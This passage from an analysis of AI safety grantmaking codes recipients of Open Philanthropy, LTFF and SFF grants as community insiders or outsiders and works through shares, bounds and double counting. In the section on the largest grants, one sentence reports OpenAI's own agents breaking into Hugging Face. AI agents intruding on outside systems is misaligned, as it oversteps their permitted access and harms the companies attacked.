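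Adding the community grants raises the insider share if insiders get a larger fraction of the community money than of the AI money. They almost certainly do under any sensible test of who counts as an insider, since many of these grants were meant to help the community grow.

The community grants are harder to classify. Some clearly belong in a count of AI safety money. Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a $140,000 grant for a conference on artificial general intelligence, which Open Philanthropy filed under capacity building. BlueDot Impact, which trains people in AI safety, received $2 million under the community label in 2022. Other grants under that label are hard to count as AI safety grants, including $609,000 for translation projects related to effective altruism and $95,000 for an effective-altruism curriculum for school debaters.

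The fairest main measure would include every grant whose stated purpose is mainly AI, whatever its label, with the AI-only and combined shares reported alongside it. The bulletin's $400 million for 2025 adds the two funds together, so it is closer to the combined version. A critic who uses that total and a defender who uses only the AI fund could reach very different answers, even if both calculate correctly.

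Recipient names can be misleading under both labels. The training programme MATS received about $5 million in 2022 but is not listed as a recipient. The money came through two grants to BERI, one to a charity called AI Safety Support, and one to the AI company Conjecture for a London branch. Coding by organization would split one programme among three recipients with different ties. A $37,000 grant to the University of Queensland paid for an online course on effective altruism, though the recipient looks like an outsider.

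### Two earlier breakdowns

Several people have analysed the database for other reasons. In October 2024, Thomas Barnes posted *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* after spending a few hours on the grants. He downloaded the list, kept the grants labelled AI, removed those about policy and sorted the rest by research area. He mostly relied on the grant's title alone, and he warned that there were definitely errors.

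Barnes found $28 million in technical safety grants for 2024 up to that point. Evaluations and benchmarks, which measure what AI systems can do, accounted for 68% of it, mostly because of one call for proposals. He calculated that funding for other technical safety work had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024, a drop of 83% in two years.

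That decline has since reversed. Coefficient Giving puts its technical safety grants at $46 million for all of 2024 and $157 million for 2025. The difference between $28 million and $46 million probably comes from grants made in the last months of the year, grants that staff hadn't yet posted, and perhaps a different definition of technical safety.

In 2022, Vasco Grilo analysed 107 AI grants as part of a paid work trial at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI. Grilo converted the amounts to 2020 dollars and fitted linear trends. The date of a grant explained only 0.4% of the variation in grant size. Annual totals rose by about $9.3 million a year between 2015 and 2021, but with only seven yearly totals, the trend could have been chance (p = 0.11). The trend would also have predicted later growth poorly, since Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants grew by $111 million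 between 2024 and 2025, roughly ten times Grilo's yearly figure after adjusting for inflation.

Only three grants in the downloadable file had the AI label, but the website showed it on many more, so Grilo relied on the website. A researcher who had only filtered the file would have missed almost all the AI grants. It is therefore worth checking a download against the website, or against an independent copy such as the 2,625 grants in Longterm Wiki, before calculating anything.

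Neither Barnes nor Grilo classified the recipients by their ties to effective altruism or the rationalists, and nobody else appears to have published such a classification of these grants.

### The largest grants

The table below lists nine of the largest AI entries and announcements from 2017 to 2026, with the founder test result for each. The test uses the same one-founder threshold as in the five hard cases. For universities, it is applied to the centre or team that received the money.

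| Recipient | Year | Amount | Founder took part earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | 2026 | $160 million | Yes |
| CSET, at Georgetown | 2019 | $55 million | Yes |
| CSET, at Georgetown | 2021 | $38.9 million | Yes |
| Redwood Research | 2025 | $36.6 million | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2017 | $30 million | Disputed |
| Alignment projects, no recipient named | 2022 | $14.5 million | Unknown |
| MIT, research on AI trends | 2022 | $13.3 million | Unknown |
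| Redwood Research | 2022 | $10.7 million | Yes |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | $9.4 million | Yes |

Redwood is one of the easier organizations to code because its co-founder Buck Shlegeris had worked at MIRI. The 2025 figure comes from Stan, who also reports that OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate a break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's own agents. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* gives some extra support for Resolution's code, since it describes Timaeus as having merged with Resolution, which is a closer connection than supplying some of its staff.

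OpenAI is "disputed" because Elon Musk, one of its founders, spoke on a panel at EA Global a few months before its launch in 2015. A coder who counts any appearance at the movement's conferences would mark OpenAI as an insider. Most people would find that absurd, which is a good reason to set a higher threshold.

The nine entries total $368 million. Clear insiders received $311 million, so the lower bound on insiders' share is 84%. The upper bound is 100% because this method classes no recipient on the list as a clear outsider. Six of the nine entries went to clear insiders, or nine of twelve if the coder counts the four grants in Redwood's 2021 entry separately.

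That looks like strong support for the weak form of the charge, but it depends heavily on how the coder treats universities. If the coder classifies the university instead of the centre, CSET and the MIT team count as outsiders, because Georgetown and MIT are much older than effective altruism, and the bounds fall to 59% and 71%. Coding the centre makes more sense for CSET, where Matheny's leadership was part of the case for the grant. Still, anyone who quotes 84% should say that a quarter of the money on the list went to a centre at Georgetown.

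Nine grants chosen for their size also can't represent the hundreds of smaller ones, many of which went to academics. For example, Open Philanthropy gave ETH Zürich $130,000 for a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can attack defences described in research papers. In 2022 it also funded work at Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Purdue and Stanford. CHAI's original $5.6 million grant, which was large for a university centre in 2016, is too small to appear in the table.

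Some organizations are missing because their announcements don't separate one funder's money from another's. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) reports FAR.AI's commitments for 2025 as a single total and names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and CSET among the main supporters. CSET's presence on that list shows that grant recipients can also be funders. Resolution will be one too, since its base funding includes a small regranting budget.

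Resolution has a large effect on any total that includes it. Without it, the lower bound for the other eight entries is 72%. The effect on a single year is easy to calculate. Let w be the large grant's fraction of all the year's AI money, and r the insider share of everything else. Then:

insider share = r × (1 − w) + w, if the large recipient is an insider

insider share = r × (1 − w), if it is an outsider

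If Coefficient Giving commits exactly $1 billion to AI in 2026, Resolution's share, w, is 16%. If half of the remaining money goes to insiders, their total share is 58% with Resolution counted as an insider and 42% with it counted as an outsider, so the classification of this one organization determines whether most of the money went to insiders.

The size of the grant isn't fixed either. Resolution will receive a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well its hiring goes and how much computing power it needs. If none of the conditional money is paid, w falls to about 11% and the two results change to 56% and 44%. A researcher should count the base in 2026 and add the rest only when Coefficient Giving releases it.

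Redwood's $36.6 million grant was about 9% of the bulletin's total for 2025, although it was one of 226 grants. In earlier years, smaller grants were enough to make up a similar share.

### Good Ventures' withdrawal and the money from other donors

In 2024, Good Ventures stopped funding some kinds of work that Open Philanthropy had previously supported, including some closely linked to the rationalists. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, gave the most detailed public account of what this meant. Habryka argued that Good Ventures had ruled out organizations with particular associations, however good their other work was, and that the announcement misleadingly described this as a withdrawal from certain causes. Habryka believed that MIRI, CFAR, Lightcone, LTFF and the organizers of several rationality camps could no longer get money for the work they considered most important.

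Habryka had a stake in this, since Lightcone was one of the organizations that had lost support, and acknowledged that parts of the account were speculation. Habryka also thought, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood probably couldn't get Open Philanthropy's money either, but Redwood received its $36.6 million the following year.

In 2022, Lightcone received $4.5 million, the European Summer Program on Rationality $4.7 million, and CFAR $700,000 for SPARC, another summer programme. Together these grants made up about 14% of the money under the community growth label. None had the AI label, so anyone who tracked only AI-labelled grants would have seen no change when funding of this kind stopped.

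The withdrawal counts against the simplest version of the charge, because some of the people who had been in the community longest lost their funding. Habryka complained that ties to certain groups had become a disadvantage. But insiders as a whole may not have done worse. The money could have moved from rationalists to effective altruists with better reputations in Washington, and a single "insider" code would not show that shift. Recording the two communities separately would solve this problem with little extra work.

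The database doesn't show how much of the lost money other donors replaced. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly advised more than 20 other philanthropists interested in catastrophic risks. In about a year, it had helped move tens of millions of dollars from donors other than Good Ventures to organizations working on those risks, including some that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. When such a donor pays a grantee directly, the money may not appear in Open Philanthropy's list, even if its staff found the grantee and made the case for the grant.

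The size of this advised money is disputed. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser replied that this wasn't true, including for the AI governance and policy team. The published totals are more consistent with Muehlhauser's view. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports more than $100 million from other donors in 2024, and its chief executive's letter gives a 2025 figure of over $200 million out of more than $1 billion, or roughly 20%. But Habryka was counting only money that wouldn't have gone to the same places without the advice, which is a smaller amount and much harder to measure. Both totals also cover every cause, so they don't settle the dispute for AI.

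The missing money could also bias the share in either direction. Rationalist groups that Good Ventures had stopped funding were clearly insiders, so leaving out their replacement funding makes the insider share look too low. But some of the other advised grants went to right-of-centre policy groups. Good Ventures had told Open Philanthropy that it wasn't the right funder for some of that work, so Muehlhauser's team recommended it to other donors. Conservative policy groups seem less likely to have founders from these communities, since Muehlhauser says most people in AI governance are personally left of centre. Leaving those grants out would make the insider share look too high.

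Muehlhauser denied that a lack of money was holding back conservative AI policy work. He said the team had looked for good opportunities for years and found only a few, and that millions of dollars were available for more. Habryka answered that Open Philanthropy didn't meet most of the people who could do the work. These accounts can both be true, because a funder that finds most of its grantees through its own research can sincerely report a shortage of candidates while overlooking people outside its network.

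Muehlhauser also said that most of the team's AI money went to developing talent and to basic research, and relatively little to campaigns for particular policies. He added that Open Philanthropy had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk at all. That is a reasonable answer to the accusation that it pays people to agree with it. It is a weaker answer to the charge that it funds a small circle, because people who know one another well can still disagree on such points.

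Muehlhauser's description of AI as a minority of Open Philanthropy's work was true in 2024 but is now out of date. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving is on track to direct about $2 billion in 2026, so the $1 billion it expects to commit to AI would be about half of the total.

Some of Moskovitz's money is also reaching the rationalists again through Lightcone Commons, the funding platform that Habryka announced in 2026. According to the bulletin, Moskovitz is one of its initial donors. The platform's grants need to be counted separately, because a search of Coefficient Giving's lists may not find them.

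## The Long-Term Future Fund's grants to individuals

LTFF's record is far smaller than Open Philanthropy's, but it still lists many individual grantees by name, which Open Philanthropy mostly stopped doing in 2023. Most of the recent entries are stipends, which pay one person to spend some months on research, study or a change of career. The fund's managers often aim to pay new grantees about 70% of what they would earn in industry.

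Because an individual has no founders or staff to look up, a coder can at best apply the founder test to the grantee, asking whether they took part in the community before receiving the money. This is harder for a student than for the head of a think tank, partly because the grant may itself bring the student into the community. In 2022, LTFF gave one person $1,800 to attend a CFAR workshop and another $1,600 to travel to a conference and meet people at an effective-altruist hub. Either recipient could have had no ties to the community when the grant was awarded and still have counted as an insider a month later under a loose version of the test.

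Training programmes have the same effect more slowly. LTFF gave MATS $316,000 in June 2022. Over the next ten months it approved at least seven grants, together worth about $461,000, to people who were continuing research from MATS or extending their time there. If MATS counts as a community body, these recipients were already insiders when they got their stipends, but LTFF had helped pay for the programme that made them so.

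Repeat grants make this problem worse. In 2019, LTFF awarded Alex Turner, then a doctoral student, $30,000 for work on AI alignment. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report praised Turner for reviewing mathematics textbooks on LessWrong. It is unclear whether that is enough participation to count as a tie. By April 2023 the fund had approved five more grants, one of them for a whole team, bringing the total to about $457,000. Counting the first grant as a tie would turn the other $427,000 or so into insider money, which repeats the circularity of the funding test.

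It makes more sense to code each person as an insider or outsider once, at the time of their first grant from any of the three funders, and to keep that code for later grants. A second figure could use each person's status at the time of each grant. The difference between the two figures would show how much of the insider share comes from people who became insiders through the funders' grants.

Some grants listed under a person's name funded organizations. LTFF's table lists the $316,000 for MATS under Victor Warlop, one of the MATS organizers. Two grants for PIBBSS, a research fellowship, appear under Nora Ammann's name and total $280,200. A coder should read each grant's description and, where the money paid for a programme, classify the programme.

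### Grants without names

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers the 16 months from January 2022. The fund's managers recommended $13.0 million in that time and paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants. They accepted 50.0% of applications, or 37.4% counting desk rejections (applications turned down without a full evaluation). Fifty-two grantees, who received $1.41 million in total, asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants.

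*May 2023 to March 2024*, the next report (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024), separates grantees who wanted no public report from those who only wanted their names removed. The earlier report's table also has anonymous entries, in addition to the 52 undisclosed grants. The table below gives the number of those entries, and the percentages of money are calculated from the amounts paid.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
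|---|---|---|
| Recommended | $13.0 million | $6.29 million |
| Paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Acceptance rate without desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Acceptance rate with desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Undisclosed grants | 52, worth $1.41 million | 13, worth $0.53 million |
| Undisclosed share of money | 12% | 10% |
| Listed without a name | 69, worth $2.06 million | 25, worth $0.79 million |
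| Undisclosed and unnamed share of money | 29% | 25% |

The percentages are approximate because the fund had approved some grants that it had not yet paid. Using recommended money as the denominator would lower the 29% to 27%. The figures also include grants for biosecurity and other causes. A study of AI safety would have to exclude these, which is impossible for the undisclosed grants.

The acceptance rate fell by about half between the two reports. Managers had raised their standard at the end of 2022, when there was less money for this kind of work, and Zhang and colleagues say the standard peaked around September 2023. Neither report breaks down applicants by community ties, so the acceptance rates can't show whether grant decisions were biased.

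The undisclosed grants make the gap between the bounds at least about 12 percentage points for the first period. If half of the disclosed money went to insiders, their overall share could be anywhere from 44% to 56%. The undisclosed grants could determine whether insiders got most of the total money whenever insiders' share of the disclosed money is between 43% and 57%. If the coder can't classify the unnamed grants either, the gap grows to 29 points and that range widens to 30% to 70%.

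A coder could classify some of the unnamed grants from their descriptions. One paid $48,000 to a MATS scholar to continue research, and another paid $75,346 for independent writing on the sociology and philosophy of "longtermist effective altruism". Others, such as $1,500 for "AI safety research", are described too vaguely to classify.

The missing grantees probably aren't a random sample. One of the fund's managers wrote in 2023 that almost all grantees were in practice closely involved in the effective-altruist community or the wider existential-risk community, and that most of those who asked for privacy didn't want that association widely known. If so, leaving out the undisclosed grants understates the insider share. The remark also suggests that a broad participation test would give a share close to 100%, though it doesn't distinguish people who were already involved from those the fund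 brought in.

By 2024, Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity only because having a public funding source can be annoying. Another manager disagreed.

There are no comparable figures for the period after March 2024. The two reports cover 468 paid grants worth about $17.5 million, roughly half of the fund's lifetime total. Calculating how much of the rest went to undisclosed grantees would require older reports and a new one that has yet to be published. Grants from the fund's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, may be easier to code. EA Funds describes it as a bet that a lot of money is coming and that the field has too few organizations, which suggests more grants to start-ups with founders a coder can look up. But stipends won't disappear, since other funders now run large programmes of career-transition grants,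 according to *Closing the LTFF*. Those funders' lists may not name the recipients.

### How the managers score an application

Each application goes to one fund manager, the principal investigator, who weighs its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gives it a score from −5 to +5. Other managers may also score it. The Long-Term Future Fund approves the grant if the average score passes a threshold, which used to vary between 2.0 and 2.5 and was 2.9 in 2023.

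Because the other scores are optional, the investigator's opinion can carry a lot of weight. If the investigator gives an application 4 and nobody else scores it, the average is 4 and it passes. If two other managers each give it 2, the average is (4 + 2 + 2) / 3, or about 2.7, which would have passed under the old threshold but fails under the new one of 2.9. But if the investigator has worked with the applicant and, for that reason alone, gives 5 instead of 4, the average rises to 3.0 and the application passes. Knowing the applicant can therefore decide a borderline case even when two other managers have scored it.

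Zhang and colleagues describe a real disagreement of this kind. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people new to AI safety, applied for $99,330. The investigator strongly supported the application, but two other managers who looked at it in detail weren't convinced. Oliver Habryka, also a fund manager, had heard of many people benefiting from the group's help, and thought good infrastructure often provides support that is hard for outsiders to see. The managers voted on the application, and it passed.

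The managers also lean towards funding a project when one of them is very excited and the others are neutral. They think they will fund more of the rare big successes this way than by relying on consensus. The approach helps applicants whom one manager knows well, but it could equally help a stranger whose odd idea excites one manager.

Personal knowledge of an applicant can also hurt their chances. Zhang has written about projects that looked good at first but that the managers rejected, often because of surprising private information. People on the edge of the community may lose a grant this way without learning why, while a stranger has no reputation to count against them.

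*Our grantmaking process* describes almost the same system at the ARM Fund, a sister fund for AI risk, with a likely threshold between 2.5 and 3. Other reviewers there carry out due diligence after the vote. LTFF doesn't usually publish individual scores, so outsiders can't test whether managers score their acquaintances higher. An exception is a $35,000 grant to the alignment researcher John Wentworth in 2021, which four of the six managers gave the maximum score.

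### What the managers wrote about applicants

In LTFF's older reports, managers are unusually frank about why they backed someone. The fund was much smaller then, so they could explain every grant. In *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal, the fund's former chair, recalls about 50 applications and $450,000 in grants per round in 2019 and 2020. By contrast, the report that covered 327 grants has long explanations for only 15.

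The table below shows eight grants from the Long-Term Future Fund's April 2019 and May 2021 reports. Each grant's write-up mentions how well the fund manager knew the applicant. The fund checked its reports with grantees before publishing them, so the table doesn't reveal any affiliations that weren't already public.

| Grantee | Round | Amount | How well the manager knew the grantee |
|---|---|---|---|
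| Anand Srinivasan | April 2019 | $30,000 | They had founded a company together |
| Tegan McCaslin | April 2019 | $30,000 | Member of the same network for several years |
| Ozzie Gooen | April 2019 | $70,000 | They had often talked in person |
| Logan Strohl | May 2021 | $80,000 | They had worked together at workshops |
| Anthony Aguirre | April 2019 | $70,000 | Not well |
| Orpheus Lummis | April 2019 | $10,000 | Not very well |
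| Toby Bonvoisin | May 2021 | $18,000 | Not at all before a call |
| Marc-Everin Carauleanu | May 2021 | $2,491 | "Pretty unknown" to all the managers |

McCaslin's grant is the best evidence for the strong form of the charge. Habryka argued that it is easier to move someone who has already shown trustworthiness and skill than to find someone new, and that an equally skilled person from outside the network would need a few years to understand the community and earn its trust. Habryka had looked briefly at McCaslin's research and found it promising, but wrote that this assessment wasn't the reason for the grant. By that reasoning, an equally able outsider would have had a weaker case.

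Habryka's argument was about cost, though, and it depends on whether the outsider would really have needed those years of learning. The report gives no evidence on this. If they were necessary, the network member was the cheaper choice, but if the outsider could have started useful work the next day, the preference looks much more like favouritism. Habryka also said that any later grant for solo research would require a closer look at the work, and in 2021 another manager, Daniel Eth, recommended a further $80,401, mainly because of what McCaslin had produced.

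Alex Zhu, the manager who recommended Srinivasan's grant, disclosed their shared company in the write-up. Zhu had seen Srinivasan run a team of six engineers for two years, which is far better evidence of competence than most applications contain. But the reasons Zhu gave for the grant were that the research looked promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with Srinivasan. Zhu gave almost the same reasons for two other $30,000 grants in that round. An applicant who doesn't know the manager can't easily provide the second reason, however good the proposal.

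The managers rarely relied on acquaintance alone. Gooen had already built a well-made tool for working with uncertain estimates. The managers received many positive references for Strohl, who had worked at CFAR, though references from within the community, like acquaintance, do little to help find people outside it.

The other four grants show that strangers could get money. Habryka was least confident about the grant to Lummis, and would have arranged a conversation if there had been even slightly more time. The grant's small size made it easier to accept less checking. Carauleanu's grant was smaller still, and Evan Hubinger, who evaluated it, wrote that its size somewhat lowered the standard it had to meet. Hubinger also liked the proposal, talked to Carauleanu and already knew the person Carauleanu would be working with. After a call with Bonvoisin, who was about to start a doctorate on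 pandemics, Bergal thought Bonvoisin would probably go on to work on long-term risks.

If managers keep grants to strangers small, outsiders will receive a larger share of the grants than of the money, which is another reason to report both shares. Aguirre's grant doesn't fit this pattern. The fund gave Aguirre $70,000 of the $150,000 requested for the forecasting site Metaculus, but Habryka's main worry was that nobody worked on the site full time.

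A grantee can count as an insider under the participation test but not under a test of personal ties to the fund's managers. The largest grant in the May 2021 round was $250,000 for Amon Elders to do a doctorate in AI safety. Adam Gleave based his explanation of the grant on Elders's degrees, research experience and prospective supervisor, and mentioned no personal acquaintance. He also noted that Elders had co-founded the effective-altruism society at the University of Amsterdam, which would meet the participation test.

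Community experience could also count in an applicant's favour. When Gabriel Mukobi applied for money towards a master's degree at Stanford, the managers credited Mukobi for starting and leading the university's AI alignment group, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The managers also compared Mukobi with MATS graduates who had only just qualified for funding. This comparison is natural for people who read many applications from MATS graduates, but they may find it hard to judge applicants from outside these programmes on the same scale. Mukobi's grades and research internships counted too, so there is no way to tell whether the application would have failed without the student group.

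These write-ups cover only successful applicants. In later years the Long-Term Future Fund published examples of applications that narrowly passed or failed, but fictionalized them to protect the applicants. The examples help donors see how strong an application must be, but a coder can't use fictionalized cases to compare rejected outsiders with successful insiders.

### Counting the same money twice

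Open Philanthropy provided 45% of LTFF's funding in 2022. If that share held through April 2023, and LTFF spent the money as it came in, about $5.5 million of the $12.16 million that LTFF paid out also belongs in Open Philanthropy's total.

The overlap continued when the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) tried to become more independent. According to the fund, Open Philanthropy stopped granting to it directly for a time in 2023 and instead matched donations two to one, so two-thirds of every matched total still came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy offered up to $3.5 million in matching funds, and donors used all of it.

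Money also moved between LTFF and SFF. In 2021, LTFF awarded David Krueger's lab at Cambridge $200,000 for students and computing. LTFF's managers expected SFF to want to support him too, so the two funders agreed that the first $120,000 of any SFF award to him would go back to LTFF.

Suppose SFF then awarded $200,000. LTFF would get $120,000 back and the laboratory would get the other $80,000, bringing its total from both funders to $280,000. If SFF's list showed the full award, anyone adding the two records would get $400,000, which is $120,000 too much. The ARM Fund's *Grants* page also lists the original $200,000, among grants that its team had recommended at LTFF before the ARM Fund had made any of its own. A program that collected all three entries would report $600,000, more than twice what the laboratory received.

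Double counting can also change the insider share. Suppose Open Philanthropy gives LTFF $1 million, and LTFF passes $400,000 to insiders and $600,000 to outsiders. Counting only the final recipients gives an insider share of 40%. Counting both Open Philanthropy's grant and LTFF's grants raises the share to 70%, because LTFF is itself an insider, so $1.4 million of the $2 million total is recorded as going to insiders.

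The correction is to subtract transfers between the funders from the combined total:

combined total = Coefficient Giving + LTFF + SFF − transfers among the three

Transfers include reimbursements like the one for Krueger's laboratory. A grant split between two funders doesn't need subtracting if each lists only its own part. In 2021, for example, LTFF and Open Philanthropy agreed to split a $106,000 grant for research on productivity and personal safety.

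To calculate an insider share, the coder also has to subtract the transfer from the insider money and classify whoever received the grant from LTFF. This can't be exact for a single year, because LTFF pools its donations and may spend in one year what it received the year before. Over several years the timing matters less, as long as the coder accounts for any money left in the fund at the end.

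## The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The 2025 table from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is the easiest of the three funders' records to work through in full. It has 88 entries, each with a named recipient and an exact amount. They add up to $34,334,950, which matches the total SFF announced. About $29.4 million of this, or 86%, was for work on AI. That figure could range from $28.2 million to $30.6 million because some recipients also work on biosecurity or other risks. Unless another source is cited, the totals and percentages that follow are new calculations from this table.

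### How estimates become amounts

SFF's recommenders draw a curve for each application, which economists call a marginal utility function. The curves normally slope down because an organization's first $100,000 might pay for a researcher it badly needs, and its tenth $100,000 for something it could manage without.

A simplified example shows how two such curves produce two amounts. Suppose a recommender controls $1 million and likes two groups, A and B. The first dollar to A is worth 10 units, the first dollar to B is worth 6, and both values fall steadily to zero at $1 million. If A gets a million dollars and B gets b million, the recommender does best when another dollar would be worth the same in either place:

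10 × (1 − a) = 6 × (1 − b), where a + b = 1

The solution is a = 0.625, so A gets $625,000 and B gets $375,000. The recommender never chose either amount.

Recommenders don't know how much money they will each control while they are reading applications, because Jaan Tallinn's own curves and final adjustments determine the amount. *SFF is very suboptimal*, a 2026 post by someone who had just served as a recommender, says that even recommenders have little idea what each applicant will get.

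Recommenders can also draw curves that don't match their opinions. The post describes an experienced recommender whose curves gave further money no value once any applicant had $1.7 million. After the post's author objected, the recommender raised the limit for some applicants. Only one recipient in 2025, the AI Futures Project, got more than $1.7 million, so a mistake like this would mostly affect the largest grants.

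One enthusiastic recommender can be enough to get a project funded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) says it generally prefers projects that at least one recommender is excited about to projects that all of them like. If six recommenders control $1 million each and five think a project is worthless, the sixth can still direct most of a million dollars to it, whereas the project would probably get nothing if SFF averaged their opinions. Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, got a $667,000 recommendation this way even though at least two recommenders publicly disowned it. LTFF's managers also tend to favor projects that excite one of them, but an application there still needs a high enough average score. At both funds, this approach can help either a stranger or an old colleague.

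In 2025, SFF also added a simulated recommender whose curves were the average of all the recommenders' curves. It directed $3.58 million, about a tenth of the total. The largest share, $676,000, went to FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, which suggests that many recommenders saw some value in funding it.

Most applicants who reach the recommenders get some funding. In a reply to the 2026 post, the head of Survival and Flourishing Corp., which makes the software, said there were about 120 proposals in 2025. With 88 recommendations, the success rate was roughly 73%. That is higher than LTFF's rate, but much of the selection happens earlier, when applicants seek speculation grants, and the 2025 table doesn't show who failed at that stage.

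### How concentrated the money was

The top-ten share is the fraction of the money that went to the ten largest recipients. In 2025, the ten largest entries came to $12.96 million, or 37.7% of the round. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how the money was divided within the top ten or among everyone else.

The Herfindahl index uses every recipient. It is the sum of their squared shares:

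H = s₁² + s₂² + … + s₈₈²

Squaring gives large recipients much more weight than small ones. The AI Futures Project received 5.9% of the money, so it adds about 0.0035 to the index, while an organization with 0.5% adds only 0.000025. The index, H, is 0.0235 for the whole round. With 88 entries, the lowest possible value is 1/88, or about 0.011, and the highest is 1, if one recipient got everything.

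Dividing 1 by H gives about 43, the number of equal-sized recipients that would produce the same index. This is very low concentration by the standards of competition policy. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated when its index is above 0.18.

Coefficient Giving's AI money is likely to be more concentrated in 2026. If it commits $1 billion, Resolution's $160 million alone will add 0.0256 to the index, more than all 88 of SFF's entries combined.

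Neither measure depends on who runs the organizations. If former MIRI employees had founded all 88 recipients, the top-ten share would still be 37.7% and H would still be 0.0235. Many recipients can all belong to one community, and a few large grants might go to outsiders, so neither a long list of recipients nor a few large grants can settle the charge that SFF is insular.

Both measures also depend on what counts as one recipient. The Center for AI Safety received $289,000, and its sister organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, received $772,000. Counted together, they rank seventh in the round with $1.06 million. Counted separately, neither is in the top ten.

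### Fiscal sponsors

Grouping SFF's entries by the charity that receives the money, instead of by organization, reduces the number of recipients from 88 to 66. The share going to the ten largest recipients rises from 37.7% to 48.3%, and the Herfindahl index rises to 0.033, equivalent to about 30 recipients of equal size.

Much of the difference arises because some charities receive money for other projects. Lightcone Infrastructure, for example, received $1.31 million as an organization but $2.51 million as a receiving charity, which included money for four other projects: AI Lab Watch ($371,000), Missing Measures ($338,000), and the research of John Wentworth ($258,000) and David Lorell ($230,000). A coder who mistakenly used the receiving-charity column would record nearly twice Lightcone's actual funding.

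| Charity | Received as an organization | Received in total, including for others |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $2,508,000 |
| SecureBio | $754,000 | $2,254,000 |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,903,500 |
| The Hack Foundation | $0 | $1,784,000 |
| Ashgro | $0 | $1,609,500 |
| Rethink Priorities | $194,000 | $1,091,000 |

MIRI's total includes half of a $593,000 recommendation for the Eisenstat Research Program. The other half went to Ashgro, so one project can have two receiving charities.

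Classifying grants by receiving charity instead of by organization can raise or lower the insider share. The five community bodies from the Open Philanthropy example received 8.8% of SFF's round when counted as organizations and 13.2% when counted as receiving charities. But the Hack Foundation, best known for supporting teenagers' coding clubs, received the $1.64 million for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that polls Americans about AI. Anyone who classified this grant by charity would count it as outsider funding without learning anything about AIPI.

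The receiving charity is still useful evidence about a project's ties. Semafor's reporting left unclear whether Rethink Priorities did more than fund the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. SFF's table lists Rethink Priorities as the receiving charity for the institute's $572,000, so Rethink Priorities also handled the institute's grant money in 2025. A sponsor that accepts almost any project, such as Ashgro, provides much weaker evidence than one that rarely takes on outside projects.

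A coder should therefore record the sponsor in a separate column but not use it to classify the project.

### Coding the ten largest AI recipients

The ten largest AI recipients received $12.24 million, about 42% of the round's AI money. Nine of them were also among the ten largest recipients overall. The other, the Foundation for American Innovation, replaces SecureDNA, a biosecurity project that received $1.5 million. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund missed the list by $5,000.

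The founder test works for some of these organizations, but a strict reading would absurdly make MIRI an outsider, because Yudkowsky founded it before either community existed. The solution is to count every organization on the list of community bodies automatically and apply the founder test only to the rest. The list includes both MIRI and Lightcone. According to Lightcone Commons, Lightcone also helped develop the software that SFF uses.

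The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, is also a clear insider. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had written on LessWrong for years before starting it. Thomas Larsen, who later joined the group, co-wrote the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023. Adam Gleave, who co-founded FAR.AI, had been one of that fund's managers.

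The other organizations are harder to classify. PIBBSS had received LTFF grants, and *ACX Grants Results 2024*, from the rationalist blog Astral Codex Ten, lists Cillian Crosson, who heads the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, as a grantee. These grants show that people in the community liked the projects, but treating them as proof of membership would bring back the circularity of the funding test. Both organizations are therefore "disputed" until a coder finds evidence that their founders took part in the community. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center (TASP) stays "disputed" and the Foundation for American Innovation stays "unknown", as in the five hard cases. AIPI and Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, are also "unknown", because a grant entry doesn't include the founders' histories.

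| Recipient | Recommended | Of which matching pledge | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | $2,035,000 | $500,000 | Insider |
| AI Policy Institute | $1,635,000 | $0 | Unknown |
| MIRI | $1,607,000 | $1,392,000 | Insider |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,311,000 | $500,000 | Insider |
| Palisade Research | $1,133,000 | $928,000 | Unknown |
| RAND's TASP | $1,022,000 | $22,000 | Disputed |
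| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 | Disputed |
| FAR.AI | $919,000 | $719,000 | Insider |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | $783,000 | $200,000 | Disputed |
| Foundation for American Innovation | $777,000 | $0 | Unknown |

The four clear insiders received $5.87 million, so the lower bound is 48%. The upper bound is 100%, since none of the ten is a clear outsider. By number of recipients, the bounds are 40% and 100%.

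Further research could easily change the lower bound. Evidence about Tarbell's founder alone could raise it to 54%, and it would reach 72% if Palisade and PIBBSS also turned out to be insiders. The upper bound is less likely to hold than the lower one. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, is probably the best candidate for an outsider. If it is one, and the coder also classifies all of RAND instead of just TASP, the upper bound falls to 85%.

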